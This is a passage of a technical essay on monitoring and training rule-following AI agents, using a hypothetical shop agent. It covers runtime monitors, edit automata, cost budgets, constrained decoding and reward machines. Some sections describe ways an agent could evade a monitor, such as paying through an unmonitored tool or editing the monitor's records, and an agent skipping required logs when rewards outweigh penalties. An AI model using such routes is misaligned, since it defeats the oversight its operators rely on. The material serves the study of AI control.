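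A monitor has to respond before the next call runs, using only the calls so far, while a program that scores a finished trace has all of them. The two can therefore give different results for the same run, even with the same automaton.

### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

A prefix of a trace is the part from its start up to any point. A bad prefix for a rule is a prefix that no continuation can make satisfy the rule. In trace B, l r is a bad prefix for Rule 1, because a later verification can't come before a refund that has already happened. In trace C, the prefix ending with the third email is a bad prefix for Rule 3.

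*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) uses this idea to define two kinds of rules. A safety property is a rule for which every violating trace has a bad prefix, so each breach happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterward can repair it. Rules 1 and 3 are safety properties. A liveness property is a rule with no bad prefixes. Rule 2 is a liveness property because a single log entry repairs any number of unlogged lookups. These definitions don't depend on whether a breach causes harm. A ban on writing poems is a safety property, while a duty to report a gas leak at some point is a liveness property.

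Some rules, such as ¬r U v, are neither safety nor liveness properties. This formula isn't a liveness property because a refund at the start is a bad prefix. It isn't a safety property either, because a run with neither a refund nor a verification violates it but has no bad prefix. Alpern and Schneider split it into two parts, "no refund comes before the first verification" and "a verification happens eventually".

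Every rule provably splits into a safety part and a liveness part. For any rule P, the safety part accepts all traces without a bad prefix for P, and the liveness part accepts all traces that either satisfy P or have a bad prefix for P. A trace that passes both parts has no bad prefix, so it satisfies P. The liveness part has no bad prefixes of its own, because any prefix that isn't bad for P can continue into a trace that satisfies P, and the liveness part accepts every trace that starts with a bad one. A developer can therefore give the safety part of any rule to a monitor, but must handle the liveness part another way.

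### Three verdicts

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart give a monitor three possible verdicts on a prefix: violated if no continuation can satisfy the rule, satisfied if every continuation will, and undecided otherwise. They argue that a monitor with only "true" and "false" is misleading because it can't distinguish a rule that is certain to hold from one the program hasn't broken yet. One of their example rules, that a certain event must not occur before the program has called its start-up function, has the same form as ¬r U v.

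| Rule | Becomes violated | Becomes satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no refund before verification | at a refund, if no verification came before | at the first verification, if no refund came before |
| 2: a log entry follows every lookup | only when the run ends | only when the run ends |
| 3: at most two emails | at the third email | only when the run ends |

In trace B, Rule 1 is undecided after the lookup and violated at the refund. In trace A, it is satisfied from the first call on, so the monitor can stop checking it. Rule 2 stays undecided throughout all four traces. Bauer and colleagues' construction produces the smallest deterministic monitor that gives these verdicts, and the monitor reports a violation at the earliest possible call. For a published collection of common temporal rules, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions. The monitors need no description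 of the program's inner workings, unlike model checking, which examines every run a program could produce. This makes them convenient for language models, because nobody has such a description of a language model.

"Undecided" covers two situations for Rule 2. After a lookup, the agent still has to write a log entry, so the rule would be broken if the run ended there. Once the entry is written, the rule would hold if the run ended. De Giacomo et al. and Xiao et al. therefore both split the undecided verdict in two, according to whether the rule would hold if the run stopped. In ContrAgent, a missing required action never blocks a call, because the agent could still perform it, but it counts as a failure if it is still missing when the session ends.

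Xiao and colleagues prove that blocking and scoring agree for safety properties. A finished trace fails exactly when some prefix of it would have triggered a block, provided that the environment met its assumptions. Their rules state these assumptions separately, for example that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, so that a faulty service doesn't count as the agent's failure. The proof doesn't extend to Rule 2. If an agent looks up an order and stops, the monitor has nothing to block, but the scorer later reports a failure.

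A monitor can be useful even for a rule that isn't a safety property. Suppose the shop's rule requires a verification in every run and allows at most two emails. A run that breaks the rule only by never verifying has no bad prefix, so the rule isn't a safety property, but a monitor can still report a third email. Bauer and colleagues show that the rules for which a verdict always remains possible include more than safety properties and their counterparts, the rules whose satisfaction always shows at some point during the run.

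Rules can also conflict before any of them is violated. Suppose the accounts department adds a fourth rule that forbids the agent from writing log entries after a refund. After v l r, Rule 2 requires a log entry and the new rule forbids one. Each rule could still hold by itself, so two monitors running side by side both report "undecided". De Giacomo and colleagues also build a global monitor, which detects that no continuation satisfies all the rules together. In the shop, it would raise the alarm at the refund. The global monitor requires the product of the automata, so a shop that runs the small automata side by side to save memory loses these early warnings.

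### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Detecting a breach and preventing it are different problems. Schneider proved that monitors that can only halt a program, such as his security automata, can enforce only safety properties.

A runtime monitor observes a single run, so it can apply only rules that judge each run by itself. It also has no information about future steps, so it has to stop the run as soon as the trace so far breaks the rule. If it waited for a later step to repair the violation, the run might end before that happened. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

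The trace v l breaks Rule 2 as it stands, so a strict monitor would block every lookup. If the monitor lets the lookup through, the agent may stop without writing the log entry. Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce, where a monitor can prevent a seller from doing anything except delivering once the customer has paid, but the seller can still stop altogether and keep the money. The shop could likewise block every call except g after a lookup. This would put some pressure on the agent to write the log entry, but could not force it to.

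Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, has the same difficulty. It counts an agent as compliant if the trace satisfies the specification at every step. If the shop gave Rule 2 to Agent-C as a plain LTLf formula, the agent would count as non-compliant as soon as it opened an order.

A monitor that enforces rules by halting the program can't enforce even every safety property. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a resource" is a safety property, since a wait of 61 seconds can't be undone, but halting the program doesn't stop the clock. If the limit is a number of execution steps, halting works because the program takes no more steps, but it doesn't make the awaited event happen. Suppose the shop's rule is that no more than five calls may follow a lookup without a log entry. The monitor can end the run after the fifth call, and the rule holds even though nobody ever logged the order.

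A runtime monitor also cannot decide or enforce rules about many runs. The shop might want refund requests from two regions to succeed equally often, but no single trace satisfies or violates that rule. Schneider's example is information flow, which concerns whether one value depends on another across all of a program's possible runs.

Schneider's result also assumes that every relevant action goes through the monitor and that the program cannot change the monitor's state. He warns that a rule against sending messages can miss some ways of sending them, which may be hidden deep in the system. Similarly, an agent in the shop might have a tool for store credit, or a general one for database commands, and could use either to pay a customer without calling `refund`. A coding agent with access to the server might be able to edit the file where the monitor records that a customer has passed verification.

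In ContrAgent, the monitor checks a call's name and arguments before the tool runs, but it can check the result only after the tool returns it. A rule that no result may contain a card number therefore can't prevent the lookup that returns one. The monitor can still keep the number out of later emails or halt the run.

Monitors for agents usually reject the call and return an error message instead of ending the run. Schneider considered this variant and found that it doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules. It makes a large practical difference, though. In trace B, the agent could respond to the error by verifying the customer, and the run would become l v r g instead of ending after the lookup.

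An error message can also help with Rule 2 if the runtime treats the agent's final reply as an action. The monitor can then reject the reply while the agent still owes a log entry. "No final reply before the log entry" is a safety property, and an agent that gets the error will probably write the entry. But a run can also end because the server crashes or the agent reaches its limit on calls, and the monitor can't prevent either.

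### Inserting and suppressing calls

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, ask what more a monitor can enforce if it can change the sequence of actions as well as cut it short. They require the monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever actually happens satisfies the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run that already satisfies the rule unchanged or replaces it with an equivalent one. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor that blocked everything would count as a success for most rules.

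Schneider's result can be made exact for monitors that can only accept an action or halt. If transparency means leaving valid runs unchanged, these monitors enforce exactly the computable safety properties that the empty trace satisfies. The empty trace must be valid because a monitor may have to halt before the first action.

An edit automaton can do more than halt the program. Each time the program requests an action, the automaton can suppress it or insert an action of its own. It can also imitate the simpler monitor by suppressing every action from some point on, which is equivalent to halting.

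An edit automaton gets its extra power from holding actions back. Under Rule 2, it lets the verification in trace A through at once, because no log entry is required at that point. It then holds back the lookup and the refund while falsely reporting to the agent that both were carried out. When the log entry arrives, v l r g is a valid trace, so the monitor carries out the lookup, the refund and the log entry in their original order. In trace C no log entry arrives, so the monitor never carries out the lookup, the refund or the four emails. Only the verification takes effect, which satisfies Rule 2. Databases use the same method for transactions, where either all the changes take effect or none do.

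Ligatti and colleagues give a rule much like Rule 2, under which any run that takes an action must eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only halt the run can't enforce this rule, but an edit automaton can. When they introduced edit automata in an earlier article, *Edit automata*, they assumed that every program eventually stops. Under that assumption, edit automata can enforce every computable rule that the empty trace satisfies, including any that are liveness properties.

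This is no longer true for programs that may run forever. Suppose an agent serves customers around the clock, the shop requires a separate log entry for each order, and the agent always opens the next order before it logs the previous one. Every order gets its entry, so the run obeys the rule. But some order is always still unlogged, so the monitor can never release the calls it is holding. Ligatti and colleagues show the same problem with a program that opens and closes two resources in overlapping turns.

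The weakness of this approach for an agent with tools is that the monitor can't always pretend an action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide not to send it. The shop's emails and refunds both pose this problem because they involve outsiders. The lookup is also difficult because the agent needs the contents of the order to decide what to do next. If the monitor runs the lookup to get them, the lookup has happened and the log entry is required.

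Inserting a call looks more promising for Rule 2. If the runtime announces the end of the run as an action, the monitor can write the missing log entry just before it, and trace C becomes v l r e e e e g. The monitor doesn't have to pretend anything, but somebody has to decide what the entry says, and the monitor needs permission to write it. Ligatti and colleagues mention actions that a monitor can't insert because it lacks a secret key. A monitor that wrote an entry immediately after every lookup would turn trace A into v l g r g, with two entries instead of one. This insertion is transparent only if the shop considers the two runs equivalent. The monitor can't repair trace B by inserting a verification, because only the customer can supply the answers.

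### Cost budgets for soft rules

The monitor described so far doesn't use the weights. If it blocks every call that would violate a rule, it blocks the third email. That makes Rule 3 a hard rule, which is not what the shop intended when it gave surplus emails a weight of 1. If the monitor only reports surplus emails, the weight has no effect on the run.

A cost budget is a compromise between the two. The monitor adds up the weights as the agent works and blocks any call that would bring the total above a fixed limit. Because no weight is negative, once the total exceeds the limit, no later action can bring it back down. Staying within the budget is therefore a safety property, which a monitor can enforce by halting or blocking. ContrAgent already counts quantities that add up over a session, such as calls to a tool or tokens used, and could track total weight the same way.

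With a budget of 4, the monitor blocks the refund in trace B because it would add 10. In trace D, the first two emails add nothing and the next four bring the total to 4, so the monitor blocks the seventh. Trace C has only two surplus emails, which add 2, so it passes every check. The run then ends without a log entry, which adds 3 and brings the total to 5. This exceeds the budget even though the monitor followed its rule correctly at every call.

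The 3 is a final weight, which can disappear when the agent makes another call, so the monitor reserves it. Before each call, the monitor calculates the total weight the run would have if it ended right after that call, and blocks the call if the total is above 4. In trace C, the lookup reserves 3. The refund and the first two emails add nothing, and the third email raises the total to 4. The fourth would raise it to 5, so the monitor blocks it until the agent has written the log entry. The log entry frees the reserved 3, and the fourth email can then be sent, for a total of 2.

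With the reserve, the cost stays within the budget wherever the run ends, even if the server crashes. The reserve also works if the shop assigns a cost of 3 to every unlogged lookup. A second lookup would then raise the reserve to 6, so the agent has to log the first order before opening another.

The reserve blocks some harmless runs. The trace v l r e e e e g has a final cost of only 2, but the monitor stops it at the fourth email. The monitor isn't transparent in Ligatti and colleagues' sense, because it enforces a stricter rule, that every prefix of the run would be within budget as a complete run. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the original one but forbids some acceptable runs. Here the restriction is minor, since the agent only has to write the log entry earlier. Cutting the budget to 1 and dropping the reserve would also keep the final cost within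 4, but then no run could include a fourth email, logged or not.

*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) gives the general theory behind this difference. It extends safety and liveness from yes-or-no rules to functions that give each trace a number, with higher numbers better. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (2025) states that every such function is the minimum of a safety part and a liveness part, just as every yes-or-no rule combines one of each. The safety part corresponds to the best result still possible. At the end of trace C, the lowest cost still possible is 2, since a log entry could follow, and a budget without a reserve controls this number. The actual cost of 5 becomes certain only when the run stops. The theory deals with infinite traces, and the 2023 paper leaves weighted automata over semirings, which the shop uses,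 for later study.

An agent under a budget of 4 can send six pointless emails as easily as six useful ones, because the budget doesn't make it weigh whether they are worth sending. The budget also has to fit the weights. Any budget below 10 makes Rule 1 a hard rule, and a budget of 10 permits one unverified refund per run. If a customer can get a new budget by starting a new conversation, the shop should probably track the total per customer rather than per run.

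### Enforcement while the model writes

The monitors described so far wait for a complete tool call, but a monitor can also step in earlier, while the model is still writing the call. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a separate program picks one.

Koo, Liu and He (2024) describe the basic method in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*. An automaton for the permitted text runs alongside the model. At each step, the program looks up which tokens have a transition from the current state, masks all the others so that the model can't pick them, and then updates the state. To apply Rule 1, the shop would leave the refund tool's name out of the permitted text while the customer is unverified.

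Tokens rarely line up with the parts of a call, which makes it harder to restrict a model's output to permitted text. In `foo(x="bar")`, one token might contain the argument name, the equals sign and the opening quotation mark. Koo and colleagues write the conversion from tokens to characters as an automaton with output, then combine it with the automaton for the permitted text. The result is an automaton that reads tokens directly.

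Masking can also apply to the token that ends the text. In Koo and colleagues' method, this token is available only in an accepting state, so the shop could keep the agent from finishing while a required log entry is missing. But the agent might then send emails until it reaches its limit on calls, without ever writing the entry. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in structured text, where a model can keep opening brackets, each of them permitted, until it has no room to close them and the text is invalid.

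Their remedy is to work backwards from the end. For each state and number of remaining steps, the program calculates whether the automaton can still reach an accepting state, and it masks every token that would make this impossible. The same calculation works for a limit on calls. If one call is left and a log entry is still required, the agent can only write that entry. If no entry is required, it can do anything except a lookup. Rule 2 then holds in every run that reaches its limit or that the agent chooses to end, but a crash can still end a run before the rule is satisfied.

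Masking also distorts the model's choices. Suppose that, without a monitor, the model starts half of its runs with a verification and half with a lookup. After a verification, it always obeys Rule 1. After a lookup, it goes straight to the refund 90% of the time and verifies the customer first the other 10%. Among the runs that obey the rule, 0.05 out of 0.55, or about 9%, start with a lookup. Masking raises that share to 50%. Both first calls are permitted, so half of the runs still start with a lookup, and the mask then forces all of them to verify the customer before the refund, which the model rarely did on its own.

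Both kinds of run obey Rule 1, so the distortion might not matter here, but it does matter if the model avoided a continuation because it was poor. The simplest way to avoid the distortion is rejection sampling, where a program lets the model write the whole text, discards it if it breaks a rule, and tries again. This preserves the proportions exactly, but if only one text in a thousand obeys the rules, it takes a thousand attempts on average. It is also unsuitable for runs with real tools, because the program can't undo a refund that the bank has already paid.

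Dang and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which builds several texts in parallel. A program extends each text by one permitted token, gives it a weight that corrects for the masking, and redraws the set in proportion to the weights. In the example, half of the texts would start with a lookup. At the next step, the permitted tokens have only a tenth of the model's probability, so the weight of those texts falls to 0.1, while the others keep a weight of 1. Redrawing restores the shares of 9% and 91%, apart from chance. To reduce the number of texts needed, Dang and colleagues also train a small statistical model to imitate the language model. Combined with the automaton, it estimates how likely a valid ending is, which brings the first choice closer to the right proportions.

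Agent-C checks a call against the ordering rules while the model is still writing it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back, penalizes the tokens that led to the violation, and has the model write a different call. This requires the model's full token probabilities, which commercial providers don't expose. With their models, Agent-C can only discard a complete call and request another, up to a retry limit.

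Soft rules have a counterpart here too. Instead of removing the traces that break a rule, a program can multiply the probability of each trace by exp(−cost) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A cost of 0 leaves a trace's share alone relative to other traces without breaches, and an infinite cost removes the trace, as a hard rule would. Suppose the model skips the log entry with probability 0.9, and the two kinds of run differ in nothing else. With the shop's weight of 3, the probability of a log entry becomes

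0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × exp(−3)) ≈ 0.1 / 0.145 ≈ 0.69,

so logging rises from 10% to about 69%.

The absolute size of the weights matters here, unlike in the compliance score. Doubling all the shop's weights would raise logging from 69% to 98%, but would not change any compliance score or the ranking of traces. The effect also depends on the model, because a weight sets only the factor by which the odds of a breach fall. If a model skips the log entry 99.9% of the time, a weight of 3 raises logging only to about 2%.

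Reweighting whole traces also requires comparing them before they happen. For a single piece of text, a program can generate several versions and keep one. With real tools, the program would have to predict what each call returns or run the candidates in a simulated shop.

The table compares automata used as specifications with the programs that enforce them. None of the programs can correct a rule that doesn't express what the shop wants.

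| | Needs | Guarantees | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | A rule stated over recorded calls | The same verdict on a finished trace from every program that runs it | How bad a breach is; has no effect on the agent by itself |
| Weighted automaton | Weights as well | A cost for every finished trace | Whether the weights are right; has no effect on the agent by itself |
| Monitor that halts or blocks | Control over every relevant call, and a state that the agent can't change | Safety properties such as Rules 1 and 3 | Missing calls, results that a tool has already returned, rules about many runs |
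| Monitor with a budget and a reserve | Weights that are never negative, and a limit | A cost within the limit wherever the run ends | Whether a breach was worth its cost; blocks some runs that would have ended within the limit |
| Monitor that holds back or inserts calls | Calls that it can delay or make itself | Some liveness properties too, such as Rule 2 | Calls that involve outsiders, such as emails and refunds |
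| Masking during generation | Token probabilities, and an automaton that reads tokens | No forbidden call in the model's output | The model's own proportions among permitted runs |
| Reweighting by exp(−cost) | Probabilities and costs of whole traces | Lower odds of a breach, by a factor that the weight sets | Any single run, which may still break the rule |

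## From a weighted rule to a learned policy

A monitor corrects an agent from outside and leaves the model unchanged. Developers who train the model with the same rule weights hope that it will then need little correction. But the shop's rules depend on the history of a run, while most planning and learning methods assume that only the present situation matters.

### The product construction

These methods model the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to every step. Neither the probabilities nor the rewards may depend on how the process reached its current state, so a policy can choose the best action from the current state alone.

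The shop's rules don't fit this description. Suppose the state is the content of the shop's database, and an identity check doesn't change it. The traces v l and l then lead to the same state. The rules give a refund a weight of 0 after v l and 10 after l, but a function of only the database and the next call must give it the same weight in both cases.

The product construction solves this by adding the automaton's state to the environment's state, much as the shop combined its three automata into one. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the automaton's. When the agent makes a call, the environment moves from s to s′, the automaton moves from q to q′, and the automaton's transition supplies the penalty. "Order open, customer verified" and "order open, customer unverified" are now different states, each with its own penalty for a refund,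 so the rule can be applied from the current state without looking back at earlier calls. If 1,000 states of the database matter, the 12 states of the shop's combined automaton make at most 12,000 pairs.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a simple example of turning one learning problem into another. Every policy for the product has the same expected reward as a matching policy in the original environment. The matching policy must track the automaton's state as it acts, so either the model or a program running beside it must do this during every run.

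A language model usually receives the whole conversation, which already contains the history, so a developer could treat the conversation as the state and do without the product. But hardly any conversation occurs twice, and the agent would have to work out which differences between conversations matter. For Rule 1, the automaton tracks only whether a verification has happened.

### Minimum-violation planning

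If a developer knows how every tool will respond, finding the run with the lowest total weight is like finding the shortest route on a map. Each state of the product is a place, and each call is a road whose length is the call's weight. Ending the run is one more road, whose length is the final weight.

Suppose the shop can verify a customer only after emailing three forms. No run can pay the refund and obey all three rules, so a strict planner would return no plan. Minimum-violation planning looks for the run that completes the task with the lowest total penalty. The run l r g breaks Rule 1 and has a penalty of 10, while the run e e e v l r g sends one email too many and has a penalty of 1.

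A standard search finds the run with the lower total weight by always extending the unfinished run with the lowest total so far. It reaches l r early, with a total of 10, and sets it aside because other unfinished runs still have a total of 0. None of those can complete the task without adding weight, so the search goes on to e e e, with a total of 1, and then through v l r g to the end. It can stop there because no weight is negative, so any run that starts with l r will total at least 10.

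*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) applies this approach to robotic vehicles. In one example, a car has to leave its lane to pass a parked one, because avoiding a collision matters more than staying in lane. The user gives each formula a reward, and the planner looks for the run whose satisfied formulas have the highest total reward. As in the compliance score, each formula counts once. The vehicles may patrol forever, so a plan is an opening stretch followed by a repeating loop.

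To solve this problem, Tůmová and colleagues put all the formulas into one weighted automaton, build its product with the map, and search once. This avoids checking every subset of the formulas for a run that satisfies all the formulas in it, which for thirty formulas would mean about a billion subsets. In the worst case the product is still exponentially large in the total length of the formulas, though they expect it to be much smaller in practice.

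Real tools are less predictable than a map. A customer may fail the identity check, so the plan has to cover both outcomes, which makes it a policy. Li and colleagues show how to find the best policy when the probabilities of the outcomes are known. In their product, the agent receives a reward only when it ends the run. The reward is the number of options minus the trace's degree, plus 1. With the shop's prioritized formula, which has eight options, trace A gets 8 and trace B gets 4. They prove that the policy with the highest expected reward in the product also has the lowest expected dissatisfaction.

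They tested this on a robot that sometimes slips sideways as it crosses a grid. The robot should visit region b or, failing that, a or c. From most starting points, the preference policy was more likely to reach b, and less likely to reach a or c, than a policy for the plain formula "b or a or c", which treats the three regions alike.

### Weights as rewards

Usually nobody knows the probabilities, so developers use reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error using a reward. Most of its algorithms receive only the reward, not the program that computes it. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that somebody has to write that program anyway, so the learner might as well have access to it.

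A reward machine is a finite automaton that returns a reward at each step. The shop's weighted automaton can be converted into one by making each weight a negative reward and having the runtime treat the end of the run as an action, with a reward of −3 if a required log entry is still missing. The task's own reward, such as a payment for a satisfied customer, is added to these rewards.

The algorithm can use the reward machine to learn from cases that didn't happen. When the agent pays a refund to a verified customer, the algorithm can work out that the same refund would have brought a penalty of 10 in the state "unverified", and learn from both cases. Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine to split a task into parts and to reward partial progress. Reward machines have the same limits as other finite automata.

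In *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) build the product as the agent explores, so they don't need to know in advance which states can follow which. Their rules concern tasks that repeat forever. For example, a robot that must keep visiting two rooms earns a reward for entering one, then nothing more for that room until it has visited the other. They prove that the learned policy approaches the one most likely to satisfy the rule.

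A restraining bolt, named after a device that controls robots in science fiction, applies the same idea when the agent and the rule come from different parties. The agent has its own sensors and task reward. An outside authority has other sensors, writes LTLf rules about their readings, and adds rewards or penalties to the agent's task reward. The shop could use one on an agent it bought. The agent doesn't need the authority's sensors, but it needs the state of the rule's automaton as an extra input.

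Subtracting penalties from rewards mixes two things that a shop may want to keep apart. A constrained Markov decision process has a reward and a separate cost, and asks for the policy with the

highest expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the developer sets. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, compute the cost with an automaton. One function turns each step into a letter, the automaton reads the letter, and each of its states has a cost. One of their rules stops an agent in a video game from dithering, which they define as moving left, right, left, right or the reverse.

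A common way to train under such a limit is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward. During training, the algorithm raises the weight λ while the average cost is above the limit d and lowers it when the average is below, so the developer chooses d instead of λ.

Penalties that arrive only at the moment of a breach are hard to learn from. If they are large, they can also make an agent overcautious early in training, before it has found out which actions are safe. Quint and colleagues therefore spread the cost out. They give each automaton state q a potential,

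Φ(q) = (1/2)^(expected steps until a breach / baseline),

which is close to 1 if a breach usually follows soon and close to 0 if it doesn't. A step from q to q′ then costs an extra β(γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)). Here β sets the size of the extra cost, and γ is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later amounts count for less.

Suppose β and γ are both 1, and the potential is 0.5 while a log entry is due and 0 otherwise, including after the run has ended. A lookup then immediately adds 0.5 to the penalty, and writing the log entry subtracts it. If the agent never writes the entry, the end of the run subtracts the 0.5 and adds the usual 3. The 0.5 adjustments cancel out over every complete run, so they give the agent an earlier signal without changing which run is best.

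### Limits of the translation

Many learning algorithms multiply the reward i steps after the start by γ^i, with γ slightly below 1, which keeps the total finite even if a run never ends. This also shrinks the penalties for late breaches. With γ = 0.99, the penalty of 3 for a missing log entry at the end of a 60-call run counts as only 3 × 0.99^59, or about 1.66. An agent that gained 2 on its first call by committing to skip the entry would therefore score higher by skipping it, even though the undiscounted penalty is larger than the gain.

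Alur and colleagues prove that no choice of rewards avoids this problem in general. Under the rule "reach the goal eventually", a policy that is certain to reach the goal but may take very long is better than one that gets there immediately with a probability just below 1 and otherwise never does. Discounting makes a distant success almost worthless, so the quick policy earns the higher expected reward. For any discounted reward machine, some transition probabilities produce this reversal. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the history in more complicated ways than a finite machine can express.

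Averaging the reward over all steps works better, giving the right policy for rules of the form "eventually b" and "never b", but not for "b again and again, forever". Suppose an agent runs around the clock and must keep writing log entries forever, however rarely. One policy is certain to do so, but logs only once in a million calls. A second policy logs constantly with probability 0.99 and otherwise never logs. The first policy is better under the rule, but one entry in a million calls hardly changes the average, so the second earns a higher average reward. Alur and colleagues prove that no single machine of this kind is right for every environment, and leave open whether a machine designed for one environment's states could be right for that environment.

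Some translations also change the environment, for instance by adding a final state that the agent may enter after each success. These translations give the right policy once a parameter, such as the discount factor, is close enough to 1. How close depends on probabilities that the learner doesn't know, so in practice developers choose a high value by default. The discount factor is also at issue in a dispute over Hasanbeig's approach. A critic's counterexample seemed to show that the approach can select the wrong policy. Hasanbeig and colleagues reply that their training uses separate runs and allows a discount factor of exactly 1. Alur and colleagues say the fault occurs when the factor must be strictly below 1, so the two sides may not disagree.

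Tiny changes in the environment can also reverse the best policy. Suppose an action always keeps a safety rule in one environment, but has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking it at each step in another. Repeating that action forever in the second environment is certain to break the rule, so an alternative that breaks it immediately in all but one in a million runs is better. Any fixed number of trials may look the same in both environments. Alur and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee, for all safety rules, a bound on its mistakes that depends only on the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

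The shop avoids most of these difficulties because its runs end. Over 60 calls, a one-in-a-million chance per call adds up to at most 0.006%. The developer can also set γ to 1, which makes the total reward exactly the task reward minus the cost. Even so, an agent can maximize this total throughout training and still break the rules once conditions change. This can happen in at least four ways.

### A penalty is a price

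Suppose writing a log entry takes time, and the training reward includes a bonus for finishing quickly. During training, skipping the entry never gains the agent more than 2. If the logging rule has a weight of 3, the net gain from skipping is at most 2 − 3 = −1, so the best policy always logs. Later, during the shop's busy season, saving the same amount of time gains the agent 5. The net gain from skipping is now 5 − 3 = 2, so the best policy for the same objective skips the entry.

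The learning worked correctly. The shop specified an agent that breaks Rule 2 whenever doing so is worth more than 3. In training, breaking the rule was never worth more than 2, so the problem doesn't show in the training record, where the best policies for weights of 3, 30 and ∞ all log every time.

A planner that recalculates its runs, or an agent that keeps learning, will start to skip log entries in the busy season, but a model whose training has ended might not. The model may have learned to log after every lookup or to weigh time against log entries, and its training runs would look the same either way.

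The expected penalty can also fall while the gain stays the same. If the program that scores the runs fails to detect half of the missing entries, the expected penalty is 1.5, and a gain of 2 is then enough to make skipping worthwhile.

### An average depends on the mix of tasks

A limit on expected cost applies to an average over tasks. Suppose a trained policy has a cost of 1 on every hard task and 0 on every easy one. When a share h of the tasks is hard, the average cost is h × 1 + (1 − h) × 0 = h. If 10% of the training tasks are hard, the average is 0.1, which just meets a limit of 0.1.

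Then the shop gives many of its easy requests to a simpler program, and the share of hard tasks rises to 50%. The average cost is now 0.5, five times the limit, although the agent handles each kind of task as before. To get back to 0.1, the agent would have to cut its cost on hard tasks from 1 to 0.2. Training tuned λ to the old mix of tasks. A higher λ might produce that cut, but λ stops adjusting when training ends.

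The limit is weak even when the mix stays the same. One unverified refund in every hundred runs, with a weight of 10, also averages 0.1 per run, so a shop that set this limit with surplus emails in mind would have permitted that refund too.

### Learning a cue instead of the rule

In training, the lookup tool might end every result with a reminder to write a log entry. A policy that logs after each lookup and a policy that logs after each reminder would produce the same runs and earn the same rewards, so which one the model learns depends on details that nobody chose. If an update to the tool removes the reminder, the policy that relied on it stops logging.

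Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent is still competent in the new situation, but it pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. In the shop, it still finds the right order, pays the right amount and sends a polite email.

If the shop adds the same reminder to other tools, the agent may make the opposite error and write log entries that no rule requires.

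A safety filter used in training can create a similar dependence. Quint and colleagues trained game-playing agents with a filter that replaced forbidden moves, then removed it. In Breakout, the agents still hardly ever broke the rule against repeating a move too many times in a row. In Space Invaders, they broke it 14.6 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.9 for agents trained with no constraint at all. One plausible reason is that an agent can't learn that forbidden moves are bad if those moves never take effect.

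### A state that the policy can't see

The best policy for the product may act differently in "order open, verified" and "order open, unverified". An agent that can't tell these two states apart has to act the same way in both. It may be unable to tell them apart because a colleague verified the customer by phone and the agent has no record of it. In a long session, the verification may also be lost through context compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a short summary.

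For example, suppose that nine out of ten customers are already verified when the agent comes to pay the refund, but the agent can't see which ones. If it pays immediately, its expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1, from the penalty for breaking Rule 1. If it verifies everyone again, it loses 2 per customer, because verification takes time and annoys people. The best policy for this agent is therefore to pay immediately, which breaks Rule 1 in one run out of ten. An agent that could see the automaton's state would verify only the unverified tenth, so it would never break the rule and its average loss would be 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

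Rule 2 is easier in this respect, since an agent that isn't sure whether it has logged an order can write a second entry with little harm. Rule 3 is harder because an agent that has lost count of its emails can be sure of obeying the rule only if it sends no more, even if the customer is waiting for an answer.

### Matching remedies to causes

Two of these failures, breaking the rule when the reward outweighs the penalty and meeting the limit only on average, happen because the rule is soft. An agent with full knowledge and unlimited training would still behave this way, because its objective permits the breaches. Relying on a cue is a failure of learning, and it can also happen with hard rules. The hidden state is partly a failure of learning. More training may help if the model overlooks a verification that is still in the conversation, but once the verification is gone, training can only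 improve the agent's guess about whether it happened.

| Remedy | Penalty as a price | Limit on the average | Cue instead of the rule | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher weight | Helps until a larger gain comes along | Lowers the average, but it still varies with the mix | No effect if cue and rule always coincide in training | More caution, with needless repeats |
| Hard constraint, enforced during the run | Works, if a monitor can enforce the rule | Works, on the same condition | Stops the breach, but the policy stays the same | Works, if the monitor keeps its own record |
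| Varied training | May teach the agent when a breach pays | Helps if each kind of task has its own limit | Main remedy | Can teach the agent to check when unsure |
| Showing the automaton's state | No effect | No effect | Helps while the display remains | Main remedy |

Raising the weight of Rule 2 from 3 to 6 makes logging worthwhile again when the gain from skipping it is 5. A gain of 7 would still exceed the new weight, so the shop needs an upper limit on the gain from a breach, and it may not have one. If the agent can't see who is verified, any weight above 20 for Rule 1 makes it verify every customer. It then obeys the rule, but it wastes the time of the nine in ten customers who were already verified.

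A hard constraint has to operate during the run to give a guarantee, because even an infinite penalty in training only influences what the model learns. Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, use a supervisor that blocks forbidden actions, as the shop's monitor does. One of their example constraints, that a dryer must not start before the washer, has the same form as Rule 1.

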